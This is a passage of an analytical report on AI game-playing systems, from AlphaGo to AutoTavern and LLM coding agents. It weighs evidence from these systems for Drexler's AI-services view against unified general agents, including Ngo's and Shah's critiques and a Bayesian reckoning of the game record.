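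The team found its first rule, Disco57, on the 57 Atari games and reports that it beat or matched the best existing methods on several benchmarks. Success on Atari alone would be weak evidence, since the rule came from those games, so the team also tested it unchanged on ProcGen, a set of arcade games with computer-generated levels, and on the 3D tasks of DMLab-30. It then added both sets to the training games to find a second rule, Disco103, and tested both rules on Crafter, NetHack and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Both worked well, although these games had very different observations and actions from the training games, and the process found stronger rules when it trained on more varied games. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, 2020) describes an earlier rule, found in toy environments, that reached only "non-trivial performance" on Atari.

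None of the seven kinds of per-game engineering disappeared. People still chose the games and the measures of success, built every environment with its observations, actions and rewards, and designed the players' networks and the training system. PPO already worked on many games without changes, so a better learning rule mainly saves work for the researchers who would otherwise have invented one.

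### Rewriting algorithms for games with hidden information

A language model can also search for better methods by editing code, with the advantage that people can read the result. *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), a standard method for games like poker. CFR repeatedly plays a game against itself and adds up the "regret" for each action, which is how much better that action would have done than the program's actual play. It then chooses actions in proportion to their positive regret. If folding has a regret of −2, calling 3 and raising 1, the program calls 75% of the time and raises 25%. Its final strategy is an average over all the rounds.

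The team used AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system that improves programs by trial and selection. AlphaEvolve picks a version of the algorithm that has done well and asks the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro to modify it. It then runs the new version on four small games and measures how much a player could gain by switching to the best possible reply. Versions that run properly join the pool AlphaEvolve picks from in later rounds.

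One of the resulting changes concerns how fast the program forgets. Before adding new regret in round $t$, it multiplies the old total by

$$d_t^{+} = \frac{t^{1.5}}{t^{1.5}+1} \quad\text{or}\quad d_t^{-} = \frac{t^{-0.1}}{t^{-0.1}+1}$$

depending on whether the total is positive or negative. In round 100, a positive total keeps 99.9% of its value and a negative one only 39%. An action that did badly early on can therefore soon get another chance. The new algorithm also leaves the first 500 rounds out of its average. The tests lasted 1,000 rounds, so that number may partly reflect the length of the test.

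Compared with human-designed algorithms, the best version had the lowest exploitability, a measure of how much opponents could gain, in 15 of 18 games. When the researchers removed parts of it by hand, the simplified version was typically about six times as exploitable on the four training games, but about 24% less exploitable on games that AlphaEvolve hadn't used. Some of the code the language model wrote was evidently fitted to the training games. A second search, for a method that maintains a population of strategies much as AlphaStar's league does, also produced parts that helped little or did slight harm on new games.

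Li and colleagues describe their process as "human-in-the-loop, not fully autonomous". They chose the training games, the measure and the parts of the code that the model could change, and took all the game programs from an existing library. Their results come from a single evolutionary run on games small enough to analyse exactly. They automated part of inventing methods, but none of the seven kinds of per-game engineering.

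### Turning written rules into a simulator

AlphaZero needed a programmer to supply the rules of each game. Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, gave this job to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their system prepares for a new game as follows:

1. It collects records of five games, played with random moves.
2. The language model reads the records and a description of the rules, then writes a Python program that lists legal moves, carries them out and determines the result.
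3. Automatic tests compare the program's predictions with the records. The language model receives any errors and revises the program until every test passes or its budget runs out.
4. A conventional tree search uses the finished program to look ahead, with 1,000 simulations per move.

The language model doesn't choose moves, so its weakness at planning matters less. MuZero needed a lot of practice to learn its model, whereas this system starts from written rules and five games.

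Games with hidden information need an extra function that guesses the opponent's cards from what the player has seen. The tests check that each guess would have produced the same observations. In some games the language model also wrote a function for evaluating positions, and the system chose among several candidates by running a tournament between them.

The team tried ten games, including four it had invented so that the model couldn't have seen them before. The system beat or matched Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose its moves directly, in nine of the games. It beat Gemini in all five games without hidden information, including an invented form of chess, and played them about as well as the same search did with the correct rules. Each comparison covered 100 matches. The opponents were Gemini, random play and tree search, so the results don't show how the system would do against strong human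 players or specialised programs.

After 500 calls to the language model, the gin rummy program still got more than a fifth of the test steps wrong, probably because the game's scoring procedure is long. The system nevertheless did better than Gemini, which often forfeited by failing to give a valid move. Simpler games took far less work. Leduc poker, a small version of poker, needed only four or five calls on average.

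Passing the tests doesn't guarantee good play. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) repeats the comparison on tic-tac-toe and Connect Four and also finds that search with generated code beats the language model alone. But it shows that accuracy on randomly played games fails to certify that a program is good enough to play with. Rare rules are one reason for concern. If a rule matters in a fraction $p$ of steps, the chance that $N$ independent test steps never involve it is

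$$(1-p)^N$$

A rule that matters once in 1,000 steps has an 82% chance of not coming up in 200 test steps. If it doesn't come up, a strong opponent may still use it on purpose, or the search may choose a plan that the real rules forbid.

Lehrach and colleagues automated the simulator and the representation of each game, but people wrote the search and fixed the format of the code. The five example games also came from an existing implementation of the real game, which people had programmed. If the generated code is correct, search can start without any training for the new game. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) later trained smaller models to write such simulators, which would make the method cheaper.

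### Coding agents that write the whole player

A coding agent is a language model with tools for editing files and running programs, so it can test its own work. *Compiled Agency* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) gave such agents a description of a game, a basic connection to it and an empty file, with no deadline. Each agent had to write a program that could play the game without calling a language model. The researchers then tested the program on maps or random levels that the agent hadn't seen.

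The table gives average success rates. The dungeon game is private and unpublished. The Civilization figures come from an open-source version of the game, played against one computer opponent at normal difficulty.

| Test | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dungeon game | 39.0% | 84.8% | 97.9% |
| StarCraft II, "Elite" bot | 0% | 59% | 92% |
| StarCraft II, strongest cheating bot | Not reported | 0% | 69% |
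| Civilization | Not reported | 4.7% | 100% |

Astra's StarCraft and Civilization figures each rest on only three sessions, and the sessions against the cheating bot produced 16, 5 and 12 wins in 16 games each. The results depended on practice. Models that had to write the dungeon player in one attempt, without trying the game, averaged at most 27%.

Some of the agents' debugging resembled what human teams had done for Dota 2 and StarCraft. One agent's StarCraft program won a game but almost ran out of time. The agent added measurements, discovered that the army was wandering because it had no record of where enemy buildings were, and wrote a systematic search of the map. The next test took 67% less time. In Civilization, an agent blamed enemy attacks for the loss of its settlers and built escorts, which didn't help. It then found in a log that the settlers had disappeared for lack of food.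 It fixed the problem, but the finished program won only 2 of 16 games.

The agents were worse at checking their final product. In 65 of the 91 dungeon-game sessions that the agent itself ended, it did no final test on a new level. When Huang and Xiao supplied new test levels partway through, the success rate rose by 12.4 percentage points. They started twelve pairs of sessions, and all nine pairs that finished showed an improvement. More effort didn't reliably help. One GPT-5.6 Sol session on Civilization ran for about 190 hours and produced a program that lost all 16 games.

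AlphaStar reached the Grandmaster league against people, whereas Huang and Xiao tested these programs only against computer opponents. Their results are more relevant to the cost of specialised players. An Astra session on the dungeon game cost about $15, and the finished program plays without model fees. In the earlier hypothetical comparison with a language model, cutting the specialised player's preparation cost from $50,000 to $6,000 would make it cheaper from the second playthrough instead of the 46th.

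### A Battlegrounds player in 20 days

Hearthstone Battlegrounds is a better test of the complete job, because no faithful simulator was available. Eight players buy and arrange creatures, which then fight automatically, and the last player left wins. *Build, Don't Play* (Ma and Wang, 2026) studies a version with 978 cards, heroes and other objects. The paper's system, AutoTavern, divides the work among six language-model agents, with separate roles for leading the research, building the simulator, modelling opponents, training, evaluation and deployment.

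In 20 days the agents wrote a simulator with 63,000 lines of code and registered about 10,000 experiments. They used PPO to train a transformer with 18 million parameters, and 23 successive versions passed their checks. The earliest version finished first in 1.9% of simulated games, and the final version did so in 41.5%.

Live games revealed errors that the simulator's own tests could not. The evaluation agent replayed these games in the simulator and reported any differences to the agent responsible. The live games led to 184 fixes, including 46 to rules and card data and 73 to how the network received the game state. They also showed what kind of opponents the player was facing. Adjusting the simulated opponents to match raised the player's share of first places from 20.9% to 27.2% with the same amount of training.

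On the public ladder, the player's rating rose from 6,000 to about 15,000. Over its last 20 recorded results, it finished first 80% of the time, with an average place of 1.60. The server's ten highest-rated players finished first 59% of the time, with an average place of 2.34. This is strong evidence of high-level play, but it doesn't show superhuman play, because 20 results are a small sample in a game with so much chance, and average places depend on the opponents.

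General language models played much worse than the trained network. On a set of game decisions, the network chose correctly 91% of the time, while the best language model did so 63% of the time. The network took 0.03 seconds per decision, compared with up to 26 seconds for the language models.

Ma and Wang report that a person typed only 418 messages, 0.6% of the total, but that percentage understates the human contribution. By their count, 24% of the 418 messages set or changed a goal, about five a day. Another 6% corrected an agent, 5% settled an unclear rule and 8% approved a proposal. Choosing goals may be the hardest part to automate. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), whom Ma and Wang cite, found that agents could complete the engineering in open-ended research projects but struggled with the research questions.

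### Which parts the machines took over

The table covers the three studies that automated some of the per-game engineering. "AI" means that language models did the work during the study.

| Kind | Code world models | Huang and Xiao's coding agents | AutoTavern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encodings | AI, in a fixed format | AI, from raw observations | AI |
| Interface | People | People | AI, though a person pressed the keys |
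| Architecture | No trained network | AI designed the program | AI, from standard parts |
| Data | Random games from an existing program | AI ran its own practice games | AI, from live games and human statistics |
| Reward | AI coded the result from the rules | People defined success | AI, based on final place |
| Infrastructure | AI wrote the simulator, people the search | AI wrote test tools, people supplied the game | AI wrote the simulator |
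| Hand-written rules | AI, for judging positions in some games | AI | None, since the network makes every decision |
| Choice of game | People | People | People |
| Measure of success | People | People | People set the goal, AI wrote tests |

The finished players fit the AI-services picture well. AutoTavern's network only plays Battlegrounds. Huang and Xiao's programs don't contain a language model, and a tester can freeze and examine a program before anyone uses it.

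The builders are harder to classify. AutoTavern looks much like the development process that Drexler describes, with separate roles, checks between them and a person who sets goals. In Huang and Xiao's study, a single agent investigated the game, planned the experiments, wrote the player and decided when to stop. The same general model could do this for a dungeon game, StarCraft II and Civilization. That comes close to a unified agent, a single system that learns and performs an open-ended range of tasks itself.

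A company could still sell that agent's work as a service that builds game players. Drexler counts developing new services as a service, and he treats agents as one class of product. The experiments can't settle whether "agent" or "service" is the better description, because people had chosen the game and defined success before the agent began.

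## How strongly does this record favour services over unified agents?

People built nearly every part of AlphaGo for Go, while AI agents wrote most of AutoTavern. The table shows what the main systems between these two required for each of the seven kinds of per-game engineering. "Shared" means the builders reused a part in another game without redesigning it.

| System | Encodings | Interface | Architecture | Data | Reward | Infrastructure | Hand-written rules |
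|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 48 planes with Go tactics | Rules simulator | Separate networks, rollout policy | Human games, self-play | Win or loss | Search spread over many machines | Rollout patterns, move filter |
| AlphaZero | New for each game | A simulator for each game | Shared | Self-play | Result | Shared | Length caps, Go scoring |
| MuZero | New for each board game, one for Atari | Board simulators, ready-made Atari environment | Board and Atari versions | Its own play | Result or game score | Shared | None reported |
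| OpenAI Five | 16,000 chosen values | Valve's bot interface | Outputs shaped for Dota | Self-play | 21 events | Rapid, surgery | Purchases, courier, hero choice |
| AlphaStar | Units, map, statistics | Blizzard's interface, speed limits | Unit, map and memory layers | Human games, league | Result, bonuses for human strategies | League coordinator | Summary of human strategies |
| Cicero | Board as text and numbers | Orders and messages | Planner, dialogue model, filters | Human games, self-play | Score, with a pull towards human play | Pipeline for labelling messages | Blocked phrases, messaging rules |
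| DreamerV3 in Minecraft | Picture, item counts | 25 actions, faster block-breaking | Shared | Its own play | Twelve milestone items | Shared | None reported |
| Claude Fable 5 in Pokémon | Screenshots | Button presses | General language model | General training, its own notes | None during play | 800 lines of Python | General instructions |
| AutoTavern | AI-written | AI-written, a person pressed the keys | Standard parts, chosen by AI | Live games, human statistics | Final place | AI-written simulator | None |

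Every system needed a connection to its game, so the interface column has an entry for each one. Architecture and infrastructure became reusable as early as AlphaZero. The need for human data depended more on the game than on the year. AlphaZero learned Go without human games, but two years later AlphaStar was trained with 971,000 human games of StarCraft II.

Someone who takes this record as support for the AI-services picture might argue as follows:

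1. Every strong player needed human-directed work on its own game.
2. The finished player could do nothing else.
3. People build AI capability in general the same way.
4. Unified agents are therefore neither necessary nor likely.

Drexler argues from AI research and development as a whole, so his case doesn't depend on games. But a list of game-playing systems can support it only through an argument like this one, and each step of that argument has problems.

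### How much of the human work was necessary?

The systems up to Cicero all needed human work on their games, but the amounts differ greatly. AlphaZero needed little more than a simulator and two encodings for shogi, while Cicero needed an archive of human games and a set of trained filters. The work a team did is also only an upper limit on the work its game required. For example, AlphaGo depended heavily on its rollouts, but AlphaGo Zero played the same game without them.

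The AI-safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had been arguing since 2008 about whether one AI project could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world, which they called "foom". Hanson expected AI capability to come mostly from accumulated knowledge of each field and from specialised parts that many companies would build and sell. Yudkowsky gave more weight to the system's basic design, or architecture. AlphaGo Zero looked like a test of these views.

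In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) counts AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of the debate, because DeepMind discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and built a stronger player without needing parts from a market of other companies. He adds that Go programs went from never coming close to beating a professional to being far better than all of them in about two years, without any program improving itself. He concedes that AlphaGo Zero is not a general AI and that Go is a closed system in which self-play works, but answers that people still took centuries to learn the game.

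Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was one more simple, general tool, like linear regression or a sorting algorithm. Computer science already has many tools that are superhuman at particular jobs, and people still solve most problems by combining them in complicated ways. He argued that architecture matters less in those combinations than the many details. He thought the best evidence would come from systems that are both strong and broad, such as the human brain, and that one capable program built mainly on one tool couldn't settle much.

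Other Go programs give each of them some support. AlphaGo Master supports Yudkowsky on architecture, because most of its improvement over AlphaGo Lee came from a better network and training method. But Master still used handcrafted Go features, so most of the gain didn't come from discarding human knowledge. Yudkowsky also took the fact that nobody else could simply build AlphaGo Zero as a sign of DeepMind's lead. That lead was short, since Wu's much cheaper KataGo followed in 2019, though he had DeepMind's published papers to work from.

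In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson says that "big, lumpy innovations" that greatly improve a system's performance could change his view of intelligence. AlphaGo Zero's residual network and its merged policy and value outputs each added around 600 Elo points, which is a big enough jump to count, but only within Go. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, later commented under Yudkowsky's post that much of its argument applies equally to the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, in which a simple, off-the-shelf design with a lot of computation beat many specialised algorithms. The language models are better evidence against Hanson than AlphaGo Zero was, because a single trained network did many different tasks.

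François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, gives a reason not to infer general ability from success at any one game. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that developers can give a system as much skill at a task as they like through built-in knowledge or training data, and that the skill then reflects the developers' intelligence more than the system's. He would instead measure how efficiently a system turns its starting knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks.

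By that standard, AlphaZero learned Go very inefficiently. It trained on 21 million games, while someone who played five games a day for fifty years would play about 91,000. Chollet's view is consistent with Drexler's, since Drexler also separates the ability to learn from competence at a task and places general intelligence in the process that develops new services.

In the second game against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo's 37th move went against centuries of accepted play and gave people new ideas about Go. DeepMind's programmers could not have put that move in by hand. Dharna and colleagues take such cases as evidence that systems trained by reward can discover new knowledge instead of only recombining what people already knew. Chollet's argument still holds, because DeepMind obtained the move by training AlphaGo on millions of practice positions, and the discovery was of no use to AlphaGo outside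 Go.

Results on Chollet's kind of test now support the services argument less than they did. GPT-6 Astra did well on ARC-AGI-3, a test from the foundation he co-founded. But the score doesn't account for the text and practice used to train Astra, which Chollet would want to count as experience.

### Superhuman players that lose to simple tricks

An AlphaZero player trained on Go can't play chess. Attacks on KataGo show that a superhuman player can also have large gaps within its own game.

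*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes training an opponent solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The opponent learned much as AlphaZero does, except that it played against KataGo instead of itself and used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. After 0.13% as much training as KataGo had received, the first opponent won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. The researchers blocked this strategy with a handwritten rule about when KataGo may pass, then trained another opponent.

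The new opponent found a more serious weakness. KataGo misjudges the danger to large ring-shaped groups of stones, so the opponent lets it form one and then captures the whole group. The opponent won 95.7% of games against the version with the passing rule when KataGo used 4,096 simulations per move, a setting at which it is already much stronger than the best people. It still won 72% against the ordinary version when KataGo used ten million simulations per move. Amateurs can beat this opponent easily, so it isn't a better Go player than KataGo. Human experts have learned the trick and used it without a computer's help.

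The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, reports that the ring attack works against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and three other strong programs as well as KataGo.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training could remove the vulnerability. One defence came from KataGo's developer, who had been starting a small share of self-play games, at first 0.08%, from positions typical of the attack. The researchers also tried their own defence, in which an attacker and a defender took turns learning to beat each other for nine rounds. The table shows how newly trained attackers did against the defended programs.

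| Defence | Attack | Simulations per move by the defender | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack positions in training, December 2023 version | KataGo gives away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Same version | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Attack positions in training, May 2024 version | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by an attacker trained separately | 512 | 81% |
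| Same defence | Ring, by the ninth-round attacker | 65,536 | 42% |

The defended programs learned to beat the attacks they trained against, but they still failed against close variants that look almost the same to a person. Finding a new attack also took little computation. The separately trained attacker used less than 5% of what had gone into the program it beat. KataGo's developer, in a comment under *Beyond the Board*, points out that the number of possible ring-shaped fights is combinatorially large, and that an attacker has little incentive to look for more once it has found one that works.

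Tseng and colleagues then replaced KataGo's convolutional layers with a transformer to test whether the layers caused the weakness. The ring attack beat that program too. The researchers now suspect self-play, because a program that plays only against itself may never reach the positions that would correct its mistake.

These results are strong evidence that the Go players are narrow. They also show that per-game engineering can continue after a program becomes superhuman, since people had to find the weakness, write positions and add a rule. But they don't favour services over unified agents, because a unified agent built from similar networks could have the same kind of weakness. Tseng and colleagues note that image classifiers and language models also fail badly on inputs designed to fool them.

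The attacks are even a reason to want something less like a service, because they rely on KataGo's weights staying fixed. A person who loses a large group to a ring will watch for rings in the next game, and beginners can easily be taught the defence. A system that kept learning while people used it might learn from such losses in the same way, although the nine rounds of training suggest that more learning alone wouldn't be enough.

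The systems that beat champions before 2023 could do nothing but play their games. The general language models that people now use to play Pokémon, solve ARC puzzles and write StarCraft programs can do other things too, though nobody has shown that these models play such games at a superhuman level themselves.

Designs have also become less specialised. In 2019 Drexler thought it would be surprising if one network architecture proved optimal for choosing Go moves, identifying faces and translating English into French. Researchers have since used transformers for all of these tasks, and one that Tseng and colleagues built for Go reached professional level. Drexler's exact claim could still be right, because transformers may not be optimal for every task. But if one design is good enough for all of them, developers have less reason to build separate ones.

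### Why these games?

The argument assumes that games are typical of AI development, but laboratories did not pick their games at random. OpenAI chose Dota 2 partly because it ran on Linux and had a programming interface. Go, chess and the Atari games produce a clear score and can be simulated with little computing power, millions of times if necessary, and few useful jobs have both properties.

This choice of games probably makes general methods look better than they would elsewhere. AlphaZero could replace human data with self-play because it had a perfect simulator and every game had a clear result. When DeepMind applied MuZero to video compression, the team had to invent the reward and prepare the inputs. An AI system learning to run a hospital ward couldn't practise on millions of real patients, and nobody can write down an exact score for how well it does. If most work is like this,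 human-directed development will remain important, as Drexler expects.

The choice of projects, by contrast, makes the players look narrower. DeepMind built AlphaStar to beat people at StarCraft II, and it would have gained little from a version that also played Dota. In the earlier cost model, specialised work was cheaper for a single game at every price of computation. A team that sets out to win one game will usually produce a player of one game, whether or not broader systems are possible. Most of the narrowness in the table therefore results from what the teams were trying to do.

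Gato is a better test of what was possible, because its builders wanted breadth. It did worse at Atari than a similar network trained only on Atari, which counted in favour of specialisation at the time. But Gato was small by present standards, and much larger general models have since done well on games they weren't built for.

The record also includes only projects that succeeded well enough for a laboratory to publish them. A general method that failed on a new game probably wouldn't have been published, and neither would a specialised system that ran out of money. It's hard to know which kind of failure was more common.

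### Would useful services stop people from building agents?

Richard Ngo, an AI-safety researcher, finds it plausible that AI services will replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before any single system can do nearly all of them. But in *Comments on CAIS* (2019), he expects the first strongly superhuman general system to be an open-ended agent.

One of his reasons is that many complex tasks don't divide neatly. While writing his comments, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and keep revising it. He doesn't see how separate services for understanding an idea and writing an essay would share that impression. A general system may well have parts, but he thinks people aren't clever enough to specify the best ones, so a system that learns its own internal divisions will outcompete one whose parts people design. He also points out that people use most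 of the same mental abilities for most tasks, and if many services need the same abilities, merging them would be more efficient.

Some of the game-playing systems support him. AlphaGo Zero got much stronger when DeepMind merged the network that chose moves with the one that judged positions, two jobs that depend on the same understanding of the board. Google's shared Atari network learned new Atari games better than a network starting from scratch, while Gato's wider mixture of tasks seems to have hurt its play. Merging helped when the tasks had a lot in common, which is roughly what one would expect on either view. Later language models suggest that very different tasks have more in common than Gato's results implied.

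Cicero is the best example on Drexler's side. Its planner supplied most of its playing strength and sent readable intents to the dialogue model, which shows that a strategy can pass between services in a compact form. But negotiation in Diplomacy is mostly about moving pieces, and players had invented a notation for moves long before Cicero. There is no such notation for an overall impression of somebody's ideas.

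Ngo doubts that services would stay bounded even if they came first. If a chief executive can't improve on one AI system's advice or on how another carries it out, the company has no reason to keep the executive. It could then connect the systems and give them an open-ended goal, such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this is dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats. AutoTavern shows a mild version of the pressure to remove people. Its agents already did all the work except for about 400 human messages, though people still chose its goal.

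Rohin Shah, who wrote a summary of Drexler's report, argued that if researchers found "the one true learning algorithm", somebody would probably build an agent directly instead of developing services first, because services would not already have captured the economic benefits. On this view, it matters whether a general method arrives before or after specialised systems are widely used across the economy.

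MuZero needed different settings for board games and Atari, and it learned each game from scratch, so it was not that algorithm. General language models come closer, because they can start on an unfamiliar game without retraining. They have also arrived while most of the specialised services Drexler imagined still don't exist, and Shah thought this order of events would lead to agents.

Shah mostly agreed with another commenter that a general learning algorithm needn't have goals of its own. The game record supports this. MuZero's method is far more general than AlphaGo's, but each MuZero player still only tries to win or score points in its own game. This is the clearest support for Drexler from the older systems, though none of them could have pursued anything outside its game.

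### A general method as a very large service

Drexler has an answer to anyone who cites AlphaZero or MuZero against him. He pictures all possible tasks as a space, and each service as a tile that covers part of it. A system that can learn new tasks on demand is "a broad but high-latency tile". It covers many tasks, but needs data and computing time to learn each new one. He also imagines even broader tiles that need more resources, AI research systems that search for new designs and training methods when the other tiles are not enough.

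The recent record fits this picture closely. AlphaZero's method worked for a whole class of board games, and anyone with enough chips could train it to play Go in 34 hours. In Drexler's terms, AutoTavern's agents are a slow service that makes fast services. They took 20 days to produce a Battlegrounds player that made each decision in a fraction of a second.

Ngo objects that learning to learn doesn't fit naturally into the services picture. He thinks that once a system can pick up new tasks as quickly as people do, it has become the kind of general system that originally worried safety researchers, rather than a service. Astra can start on an unfamiliar ARC game immediately, so for such puzzles most of the latency is already gone. Drexler could still call Astra a service, because the idea of a tile doesn't limit how broad or fast one can be.

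If every possible system counts as a service, no system could be evidence against the services picture. Ngo complains of this vagueness, saying that a fuzzy idea of a service has replaced a fuzzy idea of a general AI. Drexler comes close to accepting the point when he writes that a broad, integrated set of services would itself be general artificial intelligence, and would differ from the familiar idea "chiefly in terminology, concreteness" and in not assuming a single agent. Used like this, the services picture is a way of describing AI, and a result in a game can't refute it.

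Drexler also makes predictions that could turn out wrong. In his 2019 report, he expected diminishing returns from extending one system's ability to generalise across the whole range of human knowledge, and found it hard to imagine what that could mean. Within a few years, people were asking the same language model for medical advice, computer code and translations.

He returned to the report in 2023 to consider what language models had changed. He thought the general picture still fitted well, since developers use fine-tuning and instructions to adapt one general model to many focused jobs. But he had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, and he found the new models very different from anything he had foreseen. He accepted that they put broad abilities in a single system. This significantly weakened his argument that unified agents would be more complex than services,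 though he did not think it defeated the argument.

Drexler also concluded that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought, and that people would probably build them. He still knew of no persuasive argument that they would be more valuable or safer than a system of task-focused agents. He therefore thinks unified agents are unnecessary, but he does not accept the other conclusion that a supporter might draw from the game record, that they are unlikely.

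### What the record should do to someone's beliefs

Evidence favours one view over another only if it was more likely on that view. Suppose that $S$ is the view that task-focused services will do most of the valuable work and unified agents will remain marginal, and $U$ is the view that unified agents will do most of it. For a piece of evidence $E$,

$$\frac{P(S\mid E)}{P(U\mid E)} = \frac{P(S)}{P(U)} \times \frac{P(E\mid S)}{P(E\mid U)}$$

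The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. The following example uses probabilities invented for this report and treats $S$ and $U$ as the only possibilities. Each row starts from a 50% belief in $S$.

| Evidence | Probability if $S$ | Probability if $U$ | Likelihood ratio | New belief in $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The strong players of 2016 to 2022 were narrow and needed human work | 0.95 | 0.85 | 1.12 | 53% |
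| By 2026 one general model could learn unfamiliar games | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 33% |
| The same, for someone who expected very broad tiles | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 45% |

The narrow players barely favour services over unified agents, because someone who expects unified agents in the end would also have expected the early systems to be narrow. Yudkowsky, for example, never took AlphaGo for a general AI. A reader could choose a number lower than 0.85, but only a much lower one would make a real difference. At 0.50, the ratio would be 1.9 and the new belief 66%.

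The eight systems considered here, built between 2016 and 2022, are not independent pieces of evidence. They are AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero, MuZero, OpenAI Five, AlphaStar, DeepNash and Cicero. DeepMind built six of them, and all eight teams were trying to win at particular games. After seeing that AlphaGo was narrow, holders of either view would have been nearly certain that the next such project would produce another narrow player. Treating the systems as independent would mean multiplying 1.12 by itself eight times, which gives a ratio of about 2.4 and a belief of 71%. If each of the seven systems after AlphaGo instead had a probability of being narrow of 0.99 on $S$ and 0.98 on $U$, the combined ratio for all eight would be 1.2, and the belief 55%.

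The general models are more informative because the two views led to more divergent predictions about them. A supporter of services who thought a single system couldn't generalise so widely should now be much less confident in the services view, while one who expected a few very broad services has less to revise.

But a supporter of services who was ready for broad players can't also claim to have been confident that the players up to 2022 would be narrow. If they thought broad, superhuman players were as likely as not by then, the probability they gave to what actually happened falls from 0.95 to 0.50. The likelihood ratio becomes 0.50/0.85, or 0.59, and the narrow champions would lower the supporter's belief in services from 50% to 37%.
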